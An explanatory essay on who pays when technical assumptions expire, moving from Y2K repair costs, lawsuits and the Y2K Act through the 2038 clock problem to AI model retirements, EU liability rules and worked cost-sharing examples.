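The US government's estimate of its year 2000 repair costs rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $5.0 billion in May 1998 and $8.7 billion in May 1999. The Department of Health and Human Services' estimate rose from $90.7 million to $1.11 billion. GAO found that many agencies had not planned for independent checks of their repairs, or for replacing personal computers and network equipment. Some also used emergency year 2000 money to make up for cuts in their regular budgets. Nine of the 24 main agencies had not tracked their actual costs separately, and at least three of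 them said nobody had required it. The final federal bill was about $8.5 billion over four years, according to Government Executive's *Leadership emerges as Y2K's lesson learned* (2000).

Companies also underestimated the cost of Year 2000 repairs. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that AT&T's estimate rose from $300 million to $900 million and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million.

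### Why late starters paid less

In 1996 it cost $1 to $2 to repair a line of business code, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, the price fell to a few cents because automatic tools had become good at finding and correcting dates. A company with 500,000 lines would have paid at least $500,000 at the 1996 price, but $15,000 at three cents a line.

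The International Y2K Cooperation Center divided countries' Y2K spending by a rough measure of how many automated systems they had. The results ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. Late starts explain part of the gap, but the more computerised countries also had more complicated systems to repair, and some countries' costs were easier to see than others.

Late starters used tools that early starters had paid for, without sharing the cost. If everyone had waited for the price to fall, nobody would have paid for the work that lowered it.

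### Who bore the cost

Most of the money came from the organisations that owned the systems. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, spent $30 million over seven years.

Taxpayers paid for the year-2000 repairs to government systems and for some help to others. Congress added $3.35 billion in emergency funds, and the British government set aside £70 million to help small and medium-sized businesses learn to fix their systems. Richer countries gave poorer ones more than $100 million in direct aid, and the World Bank lent another $169 million. Some people had to wait for other changes, because the agency that ran Medicare delayed work on seven provisions of a 1997 budget law while its programmers fixed dates.

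Suppliers often passed the cost to their customers. In one lawsuit, a customer accused the sellers of a telephone system of planning to charge 100,000 customers $6,000 each, or $600 million in total, for what the customer considered a required repair.

Card networks used fines to get banks to fix faulty machines. About a tenth of Visa's card machines rejected cards that expired after 1999. Visa asked its member banks to stop issuing such cards for a while, then prepared to fine banks that had not corrected the fault. Thomas puts the maximum fine at £10,000 a month, but a news report he quotes gives £600 to £100,000, depending on volume. The fine made a bank pay for some of the trouble its machines caused shops and other banks' customers.

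Insurers mostly refused to pay for repairs. GTE, an American telephone company, claimed $381 million from five insurers under policies that covered the "destruction, distortion or corruption" of computer data and programs. A federal appeals court upheld a ruling against GTE in 2004 (Insurance Journal, 2004). In *GTE Corporation v. Allendale Mutual Insurance Company*, Judge Chertoff writes that the lower court rejected the claim because the policies excluded design defects and "inherent vice", which means a property's own tendency to spoil.

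GTE also relied on a clause that repays a customer for money spent preventing a loss. PropertyCasualty360's *Insurers Dodge $381M Y2K Bullet* (2003) explains that this failed too, because the clause applies only to losses the policy would have covered. An insurer could make the same argument about an AI model, since a fixed model's knowledge is bound to go out of date.

### The Y2K Act

Many customers wanted suppliers to pay, and Congress feared a flood of lawsuits. It also believed that the fear of being sued was already keeping skilled companies away from repair work. U.S. Congress' *Y2K Act* (1999) therefore made such cases harder to bring and less rewarding to win:

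- A customer had to describe the fault in writing before suing for money. The supplier had 30 days to answer and, if it offered a repair or mediation, another 60 days to carry that out.
- Customers could not recover losses they could reasonably have avoided, for example by acting on a supplier's warning.
- Courts had to enforce written limits on liability strictly, with narrow exceptions.
- Outside contract claims, customers generally could not recover lost profits or other purely financial losses.
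- In those claims, each defendant normally paid only its own share of the blame.

Suppose a faulty controller floods a warehouse and does $100,000 of damage. A jury blames the manufacturer for 60% of it, the installer for 30% and the owner for 10%. Under the act, the manufacturer owes $60,000 and the installer $30,000. Without the act, the owner could collect the full $90,000 from either company in many states.

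The act left most financial risk with customers. It did not cover failures after 2002 or claims for injury or death, so people physically hurt by a fault kept their existing rights.

GAO's *Federal and State Court Cases That Invoked the Y2K Act* (2000) found 18 cases that used the act, and in 15 of them the defendant invoked it first. Defendants mostly used it to move cases to federal court and to challenge class actions, in which one customer sues on behalf of many. GAO could not determine how many disputes ended after a written notice, so it could not judge how well the act's notice provision worked.

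Several hospitals sued over MEDNET, a patient records and billing system that could not handle dates after 1999. It had cost each customer about $300,000 or more between 1990 and 1995. In December 1998 Keane, the company that had taken it over, told customers it was cancelling their support under a clause that required only 90 days' notice. The hospitals alleged that Keane would extend support only if they gave up their year 2000 claims. A judge refused to let them sue as a class because the relevant act required at least 100 class members and they had at most 81.

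Puerto Rico's power authority did worse. It argued that the seller of its communications equipment had guaranteed the equipment for 15 years and now refused to repair it, but the court ordered the authority to pay the seller about $944,000 in overdue payments. Other customers settled.

According to SCL's *Battling over the Bug*, written for technology lawyers, American courts dismissed many year 2000 cases because nothing had yet gone wrong. A customer that repaired its system in time might have no damage to show, but if it waited for damage, it might lose its case because it could have avoided the harm.

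### The bill for 2038

The Epochalypse Project's *Time Integrity & Epoch Rollover Risk (2036–2038)* (2026) lists an incentive problem as one reason the 2038 repair is hard: "remediation costs are local; benefits are global". The project also points out that much of the faulty code is free software that many companies share, and that nobody is clearly responsible for funding its repair. The project itself relies on volunteers.

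Suppose it costs a petrol station $20,000 to replace a fuel-tank gauge. If the old gauge failed, the station would lose $5,000 and its neighbours would lose $40,000. In that case, the owner would be $15,000 better off for not replacing it, but the owner and neighbours together would be $25,000 worse off.

The project's diagnosis fits cheap connected devices and shared code best. It fits a bank's loan software poorly, because the bank would suffer most of the harm from its own wrong dates and so has a good reason to pay for the repair. Most of the money for year 2000 repairs came from organisations in the bank's position. Where the harm falls on others, something like Visa's fines has to supply the reason to pay.

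### Along the chain of one retirement

AWS will keep offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 until April 2027, although Anthropic has already shut it down. Suppose a software company has built a claims-sorting package on AWS's version, and the hypothetical insurer has bought that package instead of using a model directly. A driver has just crashed a car that the insurer covers.

| Party | Say over the date | What it pays | What it risks from a late or rushed change |
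|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sets its own shutdown date | Processors and support until then | Less capacity for newer models if it waits |
| AWS | Sets a later date for its own customers | Processors and support until April | Complaints and lost business |
| Software company | Can move on any day before April | New prompts and tests | Failed requests and lost customers |
| Insurer | None, unless its contract gives it one | Its own checks, and perhaps a higher fee | Wrong decisions and trouble with regulators |
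| Driver | None | Nothing directly | A late or wrong payment |

The parties with the most control over the date of a model change risk the least if the change is bad. The driver, who has probably never heard of the model, risks being paid for repairs to a car that the insurer should have written off.

Contracts do little to shift these costs to the vendor. A vendor that gives the agreed notice has not breached its contract, whatever the change costs its customers. Business software contracts also commonly limit the seller's liability to the fees from the previous twelve months. Under such a limit, a customer that pays $4,000 a month could recover at most $48,000, even if the vendor breached the contract and the customer lost business worth $300,000.

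The driver has a contract only with the insurer. This gives the driver some protection, because the insurer owes the correct payment whatever its software recommends and can't excuse a wrong one by blaming a laboratory. But the driver first has to notice that the payment is wrong.

### European rules that move the cost

Three European laws change who pays, and each covers a different part of the problem.

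The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the previous directive, from 1985, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from the lack of a software update that was necessary for safety and within the manufacturer's control. It doesn't oblige manufacturers to provide updates, but it exposes them to claims if they don't. If the owner ignores an update the manufacturer supplied, the manufacturer keeps its defence.

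Suppose a car misreads a new design of speed-limit sign in 2030 and someone is hurt. If the car went on sale in 2022, the older directive applies, and the manufacturer can argue that the model read every sign correctly when the car was new. If the car went on sale in 2027 and the manufacturer could have updated the model, that argument probably fails. The injured person would still have to convince a court that drivers are entitled to expect a car to learn new signs, and no court has yet decided that question under the new rules.

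The directive would not help the driver with the wrong insurance payment. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss. Companies can't claim under it, and claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on sale. A volunteer who publishes free software without any commercial purpose isn't liable, but a manufacturer that builds that software into a product is.

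From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of most connected products to repair security weaknesses for a stated support period, normally without charge. The period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product and last at least five years, unless they are expected to use it for less time. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting.

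A device sold in January 2028 with the minimum five years of support would lose that support in January 2033, five years before the clocks wrap. Makers of industrial equipment should set a longer period, because its owners keep it longer. But the act covers only weaknesses that attackers can use. A manufacturer may have to repair a clock that an attacker could push forward to 2038, but the act does not require it to update outdated facts in a model, such as an old tax rule. Cars and medical devices have separate rules.

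The EU's AI Act applies its strict rules for high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan, to a system already in service only if someone significantly changes its design after a cut-off date. The 2024 text set that date at 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027 for uses such as lending and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

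Whichever date applies, a bank has a reason to keep an old lending model, because replacing it could count as a significant change and trigger all the new duties. The rule spares owners a sudden expense, but it also makes replacing a model more expensive than waiting. Vendors of general-purpose models have until August 2027 to bring those released before August 2025 into compliance, so they have an incentive to retire them earlier and avoid that work.

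### Three principles for dividing the cost

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), argued for placing a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Applied to expired assumptions, the argument runs:

1. Someone has to bear the cost of an expired assumption, and a smaller total cost is better.
2. People take more care when they pay for the results of carelessness.
3. So the cost should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

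A critic can reject the first step because a total doesn't show who suffers. If a clinic in a poor district could prevent an error for $900 and a large manufacturer could prevent it for $1,000, few people would insist that the clinic pay. The second step works only for people who know about the risk. Most developers in Kim's study moved only after the shutdown, even though they suffered the outages themselves.

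Under this conclusion, who pays depends on the fault, which is an advantage. The insurer can add a state's new write-off threshold to a prompt in minutes, whereas the laboratory would have to follow the laws of fifty states for thousands of customers. For a tank gauge, the manufacturer can write one repair for every owner. The Y2K Act similarly denied compensation for losses that a customer could easily have avoided.

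Another principle is that whoever benefits should pay. The insurer's assistant does the work of about four adjusters, and a company that keeps those savings every year should also pay for upkeep. Otherwise it will keep an old system for too long, because it gets the savings while other people suffer the errors. The principle is weak because it assumes that someone can identify the beneficiaries and collect from them. Late starters benefited from the early starters' tools, but nobody could charge them for it. If each company paid only for its own gain, shared code would get too little money.

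Public funding solves that problem for shared code, since almost everyone benefits from the code. It is much harder to defend for private systems, because it rewards the companies that neglected them and makes careful companies pay twice, once to maintain their own systems and again in taxes to repair those of others.

A third approach makes whoever created the assumption pay. The builder knows, or can find out, what assumptions a system depends on, while the buyer usually can't see inside it. A builder who has to pay when an assumption expires will make fewer risky assumptions and write down the ones they make.

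This is too harsh on programmers who had good reasons. Two-digit years were sensible in the 1960s, but much less so in a hospital system on sale in 1995, which would fail within five years. The fair test is whether the builder could have foreseen that the assumption would expire during the product's likely life, and whether it told the buyer.

Under that test, a vendor that publishes its models' knowledge cutoffs and shutdown dates has done much of what it owes. The insurer made one of its own assumptions expire when it gave farm claims to a model it had tested only on car and home claims. Making every creator pay could also discourage developers from publishing open-weight models, because they can't recall the copies or know how people use them.

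The cheapest-avoider principle is the best guide to who should do the repair. If nobody does it and someone is harmed, the creator principle is a better guide to who should pay when the seller knew about the limit and didn't disclose it. A hospital that paid $300,000 for a system with an undisclosed end date has a strong claim against the seller, even if the hospital could have replaced the system more cheaply than the seller could have repaired it.

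### What six more months would cost

Whether a vendor or its customers can avoid the cost of a shutdown more cheaply varies from case to case. Suppose a vendor gives 60 days' notice before shutting down a model that 2,000 customers still use. Keeping it running for another six months would cost $600,000, with $420,000 going to 48 processors at $2 an hour each and $180,000 to staff and safety monitoring.

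The customers' cost of haste is the extra amount they spend because they have two months instead of eight:

| Customers | Extra cost of haste for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 that only have to change a model name | $0 | $0 |
| 380 that need new prompts and tests | $2,000 in overtime | $760,000 |
| 20 that can't finish testing and need staff to do the work meanwhile | $15,000 | $300,000 |
| All 2,000 | | $1,060,000 |

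If all customers use the extra time, the extension saves them $460,000 more than it costs the vendor. If only 40% of the possible savings materialise because the other customers still wait until the last week, customers save $424,000, which is $176,000 less than the extension costs. It breaks even when about 57% of the possible savings materialise. That is hard to achieve, since many developers in Kim's study moved late even with six months' notice.

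The vendor could charge for the extension instead. If all 400 customers that benefit pay $1,500 each, the vendor covers its costs and every buyer gains. But if 100 of the smaller customers don't buy, the price for the remaining 300 rises to $2,000, which is all the extension is worth to most of them. If a few more leave, the price passes $2,000 and the other small customers have no reason to stay. The 20 large customers would then have to pay $30,000 each for something worth $15,000 to them. Charging larger customers more would help. If those 20 paid $10,000 each, the other 380 would pay about $1,050 each.

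The calculation so far leaves out people like the driver. Suppose the 20 largest customers make a million decisions in those months, and haste causes one extra error in every thousand. If each error costs someone $300, haste costs another $300,000, and the extension breaks even when only 44% of the possible savings materialise. But if the old model's outdated facts cause as many wrong decisions in the extra six months as haste would have, the people affected gain nothing from the delay.
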